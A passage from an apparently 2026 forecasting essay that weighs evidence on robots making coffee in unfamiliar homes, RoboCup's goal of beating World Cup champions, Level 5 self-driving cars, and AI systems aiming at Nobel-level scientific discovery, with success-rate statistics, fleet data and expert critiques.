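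Only about 400 hours of the robot's training data came from mobile robots doing chores, in roughly 100 homes. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. The robot still made mistakes that would matter when making coffee. It could not work unfamiliar drawer handles or open some stiff cupboards, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of what it was cleaning. It also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

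According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes and then put it in a Chinese-made robot, which succeeded 91 percent of the time in real interiors it had not encountered before. The coffee test requires several successes in a row. If a robot managed each of Hall's five steps 91 percent of the time, and a failure at any step ended the attempt, it would finish only 62 percent of its attempts. To finish 90 percent, it would need to succeed about 98 percent of the time on each step. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better, so the ability to recover from errors may matter more than a small gain in reliability on each step.

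Company launches are harder to assess. Sunday Robotics introduced Memo, a wheeled household robot, in November 2025. People had recorded its training data in their own homes, including hundreds of kitchens, while wearing gloves shaped like the robot's hands. The launch videos showed Memo clearing a table into a dishwasher and making an espresso, so it can probably do both, but launch videos leave out failed attempts. In October 2026, Eberhardt (2026), in *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel*, described another new household robot as "semi-autonomous", which doesn't specify how much of the work a person does.

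| System | Place new to the robot? | Who was in control | What it did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 01, 2024 | No | The robot | Used a pod machine | One video |
| Edinburgh arm, 2025 | No | The robot | Found items, made coffee | Laboratory tests |
| π*0.6, 2025 | No | The robot | Made espresso | 13 hours of operation |
| π0.5, 2025 | Yes, three homes | The robot | Tidied kitchens and bedrooms | Repeated trials, scored by steps |
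| HALO, 2026 | Yes | The robot | Worked in unfamiliar interiors | 91 percent success |
| Tau Robotics, 2026 | Yes, a customer's home | A remote operator | Cleaned | One customer's account |

Nobody appears to have shown a robot doing all five of Hall's steps in an unfamiliar home. Coffee-making robots work in places their developers chose, and the trials in unfamiliar homes tested other tasks.

### Who is doing the thinking?

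The last row of the table describes a service in San Francisco. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reported in August that a woman had hired Tau Robotics' humanoid housekeeper for $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, but that a human operator was controlling it remotely. Companies use remote operators because they can get the job done today and because each session can become training data for a robot that will later work alone. Driverless car companies also keep people on call, who usually advise the car rather than drive it.

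A teleoperated robot cannot pass the coffee test, but teleoperation can help show whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back. The operator provides the perception and judgement, while the robot provides the motors and grippers. If a person can clean a flat through a robot, then the robot's body is good enough for that work, and it lacks the software to control it.

The reverse experiment has a language model do the planning while a person does the physical work. The person follows each instruction literally, sends back photographs and offers no other help. A failure would then come from the model's planning or its reading of the pictures, because a person can certainly manage physical steps such as lifting a kettle. Anyone with a phone and a kitchen can try this, but it doesn't test whether a robot could do the physical work.

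Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tested planning more formally in October 2025 with a benchmark called Butter-Bench. Language models had to fetch and deliver butter in an office by directing a robot vacuum cleaner, which handled the low-level driving. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent, so even the planning was weak at that time. Language models have improved a great deal since then, including at exploring the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and the best of them could probably now find a stranger's coffee.

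The remaining difficulty is handling objects. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks robots have faced, and contrasts it with backflips and outsprinting Usain Bolt. A towel changes shape whenever a robot touches it, whereas a backflip on a flat floor is nearly the same every time. Making coffee also involves objects that change shape when handled, such as paper filters and half-open bags of beans.

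### What a video can establish

A video of a robot making coffee shows that the robot can do it at least once, but not how often it succeeds. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, developers who film 20 attempts have an 88 percent chance of recording at least one success. The video of that success looks the same as a video of a robot that never fails.

The number of attempts affects how much a success shows. One success in a single attempt, announced in advance, is consistent with a true success rate of anything from about 3 to 100 percent. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is above 90 percent. For the coffee test, these would have to be in 29 different houses, because the house is what varies. Thirteen hours with one espresso machine provide a lot of evidence about performance in that kitchen, but very little about performance in the other 28.

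In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. A clip showing only its finish would give a very misleading idea of how the robots typically performed that day.

Hall set no number of attempts, so one witnessed success in a typical house, with no hidden operator, would meet his condition as stated. He guessed that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of houses. Matching that success rate would be a better standard, but it is a different challenge, just as winning NetHack reliably is different from winning it once.

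### How soon could a robot pass?

The coffee test belongs to the class "only a narrower form met", which usually gives little reason to raise the hazard. The reason is somewhat stronger here because different robots have separately managed the two hardest parts, using coffee equipment and working in homes they have never been in. Combining these abilities is still difficult, since a robot that is good with one espresso machine may do badly with another, and the robots that explore new houses best may not be the best at handling objects.

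Companies have a strong commercial reason to close this gap. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company betting on humanoids to clean cluttered, unpredictable homes, where earlier automation struggled. Experts told CBS News that wider adoption of home robots would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*). This is probably right, but adoption requires a robot that is cheap, safe and reliable every day, and a robot could make one good cup of coffee without meeting that standard.

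The other difficulty is that nobody runs the test. It has no prize and no referee, so a company can post a coffee video and get most of the publicity without letting a stranger choose the house. RoboCup, which runs the football challenge, has a league called RoboCup@Home in which robots do chores in a mock apartment. The league already has teams and judges, and would only need to borrow real houses to run the coffee test. As things stand, the chance of a well-documented pass in 2027 is perhaps 30 percent. A robot that passes in 29 out of 29 unfamiliar houses is much less likely by then.

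### Football against the world champions

RoboCup held its first competition in 1997. Its founders set the goal that by the middle of the 21st century a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots should beat the most recent human World Cup winners under official FIFA rules. People usually read this as a deadline of 2050. In 2026 the goal was 29 years old, with 24 years left.

Under this condition, the robots must be "fully autonomous", which rules out any remote control, and "humanoid", which rules out wheels. The official rules require eleven players a side, two halves of 45 minutes and a pitch of about 105 by 68 metres. The robots would also have to tackle people and be tackled by them without injuring anyone.

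RoboCup divides this problem among several leagues. In the simulation league, the players exist only in software, so teams can work on tactics without repairing robots. Small wheeled robots play a fast passing game using cameras above the field. The Middle Size League uses larger wheeled robots that carry their own cameras and computers and play with a full-size ball. In the Standard Platform League, every team has the same robot, so only the programs differ. The humanoid league is closest to the final goal. 연 (2026), in *넘어져도 일어나 '슛'…'월드컵 챔피언' 꿈 키우는 로봇들[르포]*, a report from the 2026 venue, describes robots of different sizes playing in separate competitions.

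The organisers have gradually removed the features that made the game easy for machines. Humanoid robots once played on flat carpet with a bright orange ball, and each goal had its own colour so that a robot could tell which way it was facing. Later rules brought in artificial grass, ordinary white goals and a ball that is harder to spot. The field has also grown, though in the early 2020s the largest humanoids still played on one measuring 14 by 9 metres, less than a fiftieth of the area of a World Cup pitch.

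### The 2026 tournament

The 2026 competition took place in Incheon, South Korea, in July. *2026机器人世界杯收官* (陈, 2026) reports that 364 teams from 45 countries and regions took part across all events. The Huoshen team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won every round-robin game in the large humanoid class. It then beat another Chinese team 6–2 in the final to keep the title it had won in Brazil a year earlier, according to *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (刘 and 魏, 2026).

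The biggest change was in the robots. Tsinghua used the T1, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall that anyone can buy from the Chinese company Booster Robotics. 刘 and 魏 report that 38 teams used Booster's machines, up from five in 2025, and won every gold medal for two-legged robots. Booster told Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*, that teams previously had to build their robots from scratch and spent much of their effort on mechanics and basic walking. Now they can work on perception, quick decisions and teamwork, and train their programs in simulation first.

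Booster sells these robots, so it benefits from praising the change, but its argument is plausible. When dozens of teams use the same robot, a good program written by one team can run on everyone else's robots, and the team with the best software is more likely to win. The drawback is that the legs of the T1, which is about as tall as a six-year-old, limit how well any team can play.

A 6–2 score between two robot teams does not show how well either would play against people. Bridge programs also play mostly each other, so their results have the same limitation. The winners of RoboCup's Middle Size League traditionally play a friendly against a team of RoboCup trustees, but the robots in that league move on wheels, and the trustees are not professional footballers. No team of humanoid robots appears to have played a full match under FIFA's rules against a competent human side.

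Robots' running records are weak evidence that they can play football. A runner in a race follows a known course, with no ball and no opponent trying to push it over, so engineers can tune the robot for one repeated movement. Tiangong Ultra even had a human guide running ahead of it with a signalling device to follow. A footballer has to stop, turn, kick while off balance, get up after a fall and guess what 21 other players are about to do. Races measure improvements in legs and batteries, which football also requires, but they don't test most of the other abilities a player needs.

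| Target | Declared | Age | Status in December 2026 | Progress class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee in a stranger's house | 2007 (rules 2009) | 19 years (17) | Apparently open | Only a narrower form met |
| Beat the World Cup winners at football | 1997 | 29 years | Open | No measured trend |

Football is marked "no measured trend" because the robots have clearly improved but nobody measures them against people. RoboCup could fix this cheaply by having its humanoid champions play a local under-tens team every year, on the same pitch and under the same rules. The scores would form a trend within a few seasons. Once the robots started winning, they could play an under-twelves team instead.

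The chance of robots meeting the goal in 2027 is practically zero, whatever happens in AI, because no robot team is ready to play at that level and no World Cup winners have agreed to a match. The outlook for 2050 is much less clear. Software for vision and teamwork may well be good enough long before then, but it will probably take longer to build a body that can sprint for 90 minutes and fall on a defender without seriously injuring him.

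## What driverless vehicle fleets show about driving anywhere

A driverless car has one big advantage over a football robot because its body is already good enough. People have driven ordinary cars almost everywhere for a century, so the machine lacks only perception and judgement. Taxis with nobody at the wheel now carry passengers every day in parts of many American and Chinese cities. But no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could, and it is unclear how much progress the taxis have made towards that goal.

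### Where Level 4 stops

J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International first issued in January 2014, defines the target exactly. It sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person is responsible for the driving, even if the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when prompted.

At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. Level 5 removes that restriction. In the 2014 version, a Level 5 system does all the driving, all the time, in every road and weather condition that a human driver can manage.

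Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains that Level 4 and Level 5 automation differ in scope. On a dry street in Phoenix, a taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo does as much of the driving as a Level 5 car would. If the passenger then asks to go to a cabin up a snowy mountain track, the Waymo will not make the trip, but a Level 5 car would have to if a competent driver could.

Under later versions of the standard, a Level 5 car may stop in conditions that would also stop a human driver, such as a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, provided that it gets itself somewhere safe and waits. It does not have to be able to drive outside its own region of the world.

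However, J3016 classifies a system by what its manufacturer designed it to do. It contains no test of success, such as a number of trips or a crash rate, so someone else would have to judge whether a car sold as Level 5 met that level. The question has not come up yet because no Level 5 vehicles exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

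### Dating the challenge

| Starting point | Date | Age in 2026 | The task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama exhibit | 1939 | 87 years | Automatic cars on specially built motorways |
| McCarthy's essay | 1969 | 57 years | Drive to any address using a human driver's view |
| DARPA races | 2004 to 2007 | 22 to 19 years | Finish a set course |
| SAE Level 5 | 2014 | 12 years | Drive wherever and whenever a person can |

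At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed a model of America in 1960, where radio control would keep cars a safe distance apart. That is too early to date the challenge of building a car that can drive itself anywhere, because the system in the model relied on the road for much of its intelligence.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy came much closer in his 1969 essay *Computer-Controlled Cars*. He proposed an automatic chauffeur that would see the road through a television camera, with the same view as a human driver. The passenger would type in a destination, and the car would drive there on ordinary public roads.

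The races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had clear rules but narrower tasks. Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that no vehicle finished the 142-mile desert course in 2004. The one that went farthest got stuck on a rock after 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year, and Stanford University's car was fastest, at six hours and 54 minutes. In 2007 the cars had to obey traffic laws among other vehicles in a mock city, and a team from Carnegie Mellon won. Machines have therefore met all of DARPA's driving challenges, the first within 19 months.

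The fairest age for driving anywhere is 57 years, counting from McCarthy, or 12 years if the success condition has to be exact.

### Where the fleets drive

Waymo has the largest driverless record that outsiders can examine. Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It averaged 3.9 million miles a week that spring, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

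Waymo expanded its driverless robotaxi service to 14 cities in September by adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, it announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). At the end of October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

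Denver matters most for Level 5 because it gets heavy snow. Waymo says its newest system is more capable in extreme winter weather, but the five cities in its published safety data get hardly any snow. Freeways have also been harder than one would expect from the mileage. Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and began a gradual return at the end of July.

Tesla started much later and is growing faster. It launched a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began carrying passengers without monitors in early 2026. As late as August, Bonk (2026) could say only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

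Tesla's own count of unsupervised robotaxi miles rose from 380,000 in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to 1 million at the start of September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving. Most of the miles were probably unsupervised. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) gives the fleet's pace as 230,400 miles a day. That is nearly three times the pace Tesla reported in mid-October for its best week, which was 558,000 driverless miles, or about 80,000 a day.

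Austin is the clearest example of a Tesla service with no supervisor in the car. It accounted for 438,000 of that October week's miles, and Tesla's other cities accounted for about 120,000. In Austin and Dallas, Tesla also runs the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard could take over. The Cybercab is due to start in Miami on 10 December. By contrast, the Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to car owners requires a driver who watches the road constantly.

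| Fleet | Coverage | Amount of driverless travel |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 14 US cities, September 2026 | 3.9 million miles a week, spring 2026 |
| Tesla | Austin, Dallas and some other cities | About 1.6 million miles a week, December 2026 |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | 22 cities, mostly Chinese, October 2025 | 250,000 rides a week, October 2025 |
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas motorways, 2025 | 100,000 miles in total, October 2025 |

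The Apollo Go and Aurora figures are a year old, so both fleets have probably grown. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first only by day and in good weather, and added night driving that July. A motorway route between two depots involves a much narrower range of driving conditions than a city, although the lorries go faster.

### Help from a distance

These cars have no driver inside, but people still help them remotely. J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, which is a form of teleoperation.

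California requires companies to report how often their driverless vehicles stop for remote assistance. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. At that rate, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would need help about 64 times a year.

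Some of these stops may be trivial, such as a stop to check whether a lane is closed. But the rate is one of the few published figures relevant to whether the cars can drive without help, and it did not fall while mileage rose 18 percent. Two quarters of data are too few to call this a plateau.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December that when a Cybercab gets stuck, employees connect to it and steer it like a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026). Musk gave this as one reason for the slow start to private sales, since opening the same controls to everyone on the internet would be dangerous. Like a teleoperated housekeeping robot, a car that needs this help has not completed its task by itself.

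In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the journalist Junko Yoshida complains that nobody outside the industry seems to know how many remote workers there are per car. Waymo answers that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD audited its programme and found that it followed industry best practice. Such an audit can show that the remote help is well run, but not how well the cars would drive without it.

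### Safety inside the domain

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do in the same places. Waymo gives these rates through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. Waymo's total includes every such crash involving its vehicles, whoever was at fault.

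To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where the cars operate, leaving out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes, so the researchers weighted each district by how much Waymo drives there. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32 percent of them to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may not suit every city, but without the adjustment the difference in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

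The strongest support comes from outside Waymo. IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same cities and years. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

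Waymo's overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, says its method of coding reports by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because none published its driverless mileage.

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that Waymo controls which information it releases, and that its cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon noted that Waymo's cars are empty for about half the miles they drive in California, so there are fewer people aboard who could be hurt. He also thinks companies should restart the count after each major software update, since a bad update could suddenly make a safe car dangerous.

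The point about empty cars is valid for injuries, but it can't explain much of the 82 percent difference in airbag crashes. Comparing Waymo with human drivers on the same kinds of streets partly answers Liu's objection about speed, though it leaves out faster roads. Koopman's worry about updates is harder to answer because past miles were driven with older software.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than the average driver. At 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either, while Americans average one death per 80 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the average driver, they would have two or more fatal crashes in that distance nearly half the time. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would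 reach that distance at the end of 2034, or much sooner if it keeps growing.

The evidence that Waymo is safer within its domain is good, except on deaths, but none of it applies outside that domain. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

### School buses, floods and power cuts

Failures in 2025 and 2026 suggest what the cars still handle badly. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 cars after a series of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it issued another recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. The engineer Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty software update could be the cause.

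On 20 December a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. Waymo later said its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. With so many lights out at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

A driverless fleet's average rate of remote help is a flawed measure of its independence because it leaves out when the cars need help. If 1,000 cars each need help once a day at random times, a small team can manage, but not if they all need it within the same ten minutes. Storms, blackouts and earthquakes affect a whole city at once, and some also disrupt the mobile network that remote help depends on.

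In May 2026, Waymo suspended or restricted some of its service after its cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio. Level 5 requires a car to recognize deep water and stop in time, but not to cross it.

Liu estimated that about 95 percent of the situations in which an autonomous vehicle crashes or has to give up are routine for a human driver. Even a learner, for example, knows what a school bus is. This suggests that extreme conditions are only part of the remaining problem, and that machines still lack some of the general understanding that lets people handle unfamiliar scenes.

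### Can expansion reach everywhere?

Optimists argue that a Level 4 domain can keep growing until it covers all driving. Each city exposes the system to new situations, engineers fix the failures, and every car in the fleet gets the improvement. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, most of them with safety drivers. By spring 2026, it covered that distance every 18 days. If each new city takes less work than the last, the work needed for an unfamiliar place should eventually fall to almost nothing.

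Some evidence supports this. Tesla's service area in Austin grew from about 272 square miles early in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 in December, although enthusiasts found that rides are not available in all of it. In California, Waymo's collision rate, which counts even the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest in seven quarters of data, while the company drove 18 percent further.

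But projections from area are nearly worthless. Adding 250 square miles every week would take about 270 years to cover the United States. If the covered area instead grew 2.5-fold each year from 689 square miles, as Tesla's did in Austin, it would take a little over nine years. We can't tell from the data which pattern is right, and companies choose the easiest and most profitable places first, so past growth probably overstates future growth. The same effect occurs in Ord's mixed group of easy and hard targets.

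Waymo and Tesla differ over the use of detailed maps. Waymo relies on them in its service areas, along with lasers, radar and cameras. Musk argued in 2019 that such maps make a system brittle, because a changed road will confuse it, and that a proper system should start up anywhere and drive by what it sees. Miller replies that cameras struggle with glare and darkness. Tesla also limits its driverless service to fixed areas, even though a car that works in Austin should already work in most other places if Musk is right. According to 凤凰网, Musk says the company has to check that the cars can handle especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings. Checking each area in this way seems much like Waymo's method, except that Tesla doesn't use lasers.

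The other obstacle is reliance on remote staff. A fleet in a city has a good mobile signal, a depot and employees who can fetch a stranded car, but on a forest road it may have none of these. A company could keep expanding for years and never learn to operate without that support.

The industry may also have no reason to try to build cars that can drive anywhere. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) says that Level 5 is not in sight. It counted about 8,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and cites forecasts of 700,000 to 3 million by 2035, still concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. Fleets of that size would be a huge business even though they would cover only a tiny share of the world's roads.

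People in the industry have doubted Level 5 for years. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints. In 2019 Thomas Sedran, who ran Volkswagen's commercial vehicles division, compared Level 5 to going to Mars and thought it might never happen. Both spoke before most of the progress described here, so their doubts about feasibility deserve less weight now. The idea that a commercial service can succeed without Level 5 has held up better, since Waymo has become the second most used ride-hailing service in San Francisco without it.

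### A bet and two promises

In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on the future of self-driving cars. Carmack wins if completely autonomous cars that meet SAE's Level 5 are commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030.

The last three words, "in major cities", could cause an argument, because a car that works only in major cities is Level 4. The sensible reading is that people must be able to buy or hire the car in major cities, but the car itself must be able to drive anywhere. On that reading, today's robotaxis do not count, however many cities they serve, and Carmack has three years left.

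Musk promised in October 2016 that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square in New York without anyone touching it, even to charge. Tesla does not appear to have demonstrated this. At the end of December 2025, a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported driving 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in just under three days without taking over from the software.

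This impressive drive meets a narrower form of the promise. Moss sat in the driver's seat and was responsible for the car throughout, and someone had to plug it in to charge. Most of such a route is motorway, and this was only one trip. In 1995, according to Miller, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had already made a 1,600-kilometre journey with the car driving itself 95 percent of the time, and engineers have spent the three decades since working on the other 5 percent.

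Musk also predicted in 2019 that more than a million Teslas with complete self-driving would be on the road by mid-2020. This had not happened by the end of 2025, and in December 2026 Tesla's whole taxi fleet had about 1,300 vehicles.

### The missing measure

Driverless miles, service area and crash rates show steady progress on Level 4, but they cover only the driving that companies choose to do. A fleet that never operates in snowstorms has no crashes in them, so its record looks no worse than that of a fleet that drives through them safely.

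The supervised software in private Teslas works on a far wider range of roads than driverless fleets do, but a person watches it and prevents some of the crashes. Level 5 requires driving across a wide range of roads without supervision, and no fleet publishes results for doing both.

In a fairly simple direct test, testers would choose random pairs of addresses from a whole country and random dates from a whole year, then have the car make each trip without help. A refusal would count as a failure unless a competent driver would also have stayed at home. The car would need 299 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it completes at least 99 percent of such trips. Nobody appears to run a test like this. A company whose cars serve 14 cities would score near zero, so it would gain little from publishing the result.

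| Target | Declared | Age | Status in December 2026 | Progress class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive anywhere a person can (Level 5) | 1969 (definition 2014) | 57 years (12) | Open | Only a narrower form met |

A car has perhaps a 1 percent chance of meeting the definition in 2027. The chance rises to maybe 10 percent by Carmack's deadline, mainly because general AI models are improving quickly and might supply the understanding that the cars lack. That estimate would rise a lot if remote assistance per mile fell sharply while the cars moved into snow and onto country roads, but expansion to more cities alone would barely change it.

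## Reported AI discoveries and the Nobel Turing Challenge

The Nobel Turing Challenge is to build an AI system that does research largely by itself and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI and helped found RoboCup, proposed it. The system would also have to decide which questions are worth researching. Companies and universities announced several AI discoveries in biology and chemistry in 2026. None is near Nobel standard so far, and people helped choose the subject each time.

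### What Kitano asked for

Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, called for an AI system that could make biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, but set no deadline. He started with biomedicine because its researchers publish over a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read, and some contradict each other or are wrong. The article is dated 13 April 2016 (AAAI, 2016), so the challenge has stood for ten years.

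Five years later, *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) added the 2050 deadline and set two goals. The system must do research with a high degree of autonomy and produce a steady flow of discoveries, so a single discovery would not be enough. It must also choose its topics strategically and explain how it made a discovery and why the discovery matters.

The word "Turing" refers to a separate, less definite condition, that nobody could tell the system's work from a top human scientist's. In the abstract of his 2021 paper, Kitano asks for work of indistinguishable quality, but in the text he leaves open whether the machine would pass for a person or do science in a recognisably different way. In 2016 he had written that a machine need not make discoveries as people do.

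A system could meet either condition without the other. It might write papers that experts take for a good scientist's without discovering anything important, or it might find a cure by testing a million hypotheses, which no human scientist would attempt. The second case is much closer to what Kitano wants, so it seems fair to require that a system's work match a good scientist's in quality but not in style.

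### Five steps, and who takes them

*The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a closed-loop system as one that completes a full cycle of research and begins the next without a person to start it. For example, a biologist who wants to know which gene in yeast makes a certain enzyme might hypothesize that it is gene A, then design and run an experiment that compares normal yeast with yeast that lacks gene A. If the altered yeast grows slowly, the biologist has to interpret the result, since the cause could be the missing gene or a contaminated dish. The biologist then revises the hypothesis, perhaps by moving on to gene B, and starts again.

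Kitano describes a path from simple tools to autonomous systems but does not number the stages. The grades below follow his account.

| Grade | Who chooses the question | Who decides how to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | People | People |
| Automated | People | People, in detail; the machine carries out the plan |
| Semi-autonomous | People, in general terms | The system |
| Autonomous | The system | The system |

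At the semi-autonomous stage, a scientist might tell the system to find a way to turn one type of cell into another. Kitano thinks "cure cancer" would be too abstract a goal for early systems. He also doubts that any system could be completely autonomous, because its owner's intentions will always influence what it does. The challenge therefore needs a threshold for what counts as "highly autonomous", but nobody appears to have set one.

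### From Adam to the agents of 2026

A team led by Ross King, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, built the first robot scientist, Adam. Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes in yeast, which are known enzymes whose genes have not been identified. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses and found support for 12, and that people had checked its conclusions by hand. A second robot, Eve, screened existing drugs and found that a compound developed against cancer might also work against malaria. Kitano considers both robots automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail.

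*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how King's group has since added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. The researchers supplied information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then picked promising questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and refined its hypotheses. People still set the research priorities and judge the wider significance of the findings. This is a good example of a closed loop, but the university's announcement gives no count of hypotheses that succeeded or failed and mentions no outside replication.

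The most publicised case is an enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. It belongs to the reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 Claude agents took part in the search. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents surveyed 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to the Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

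One of the best candidates was an unknown family of enzymes in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, lies near the enzyme's gene. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Records of the agents' sessions show that Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA itself. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its designers listed in advance, so it would miss an oddity not on the list.

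Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes their part as "only high-level direction", which could mean a little involvement or a lot. Bassi reports that nobody at the company knows what the enzyme system does. Claude's discovery is therefore comparable to the first observation of CRISPR's repeats in 1987. The 2020 Nobel Prize went to two other scientists, who had made CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

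Even that is disputed. A University of Copenhagen expert said that the new finding matched his own team's research, which the team had been showing to Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The dispute was still going on when Hunt covered it on 8 October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

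If the Copenhagen team found the same thing, that is some evidence that the enzyme family is real. But it also raises the question of whether the model was trained on someone else's unpublished work, as Buckmaster asked OpenAI about his drafts. The session records don't show whether this happened, because they cover only what the agents did during the search, after the model had been trained.

Anthropic's protein work in August had better outside evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target, and that two external laboratories tested them.

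Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also says that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts. This comparison is weaker because Claude had access to the contest entries for four of the six design contests, although it was told not to start from existing binders (pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*). Designing a binder is also closer to engineering than to discovery, since people pick the target and know beforehand what success would look like.

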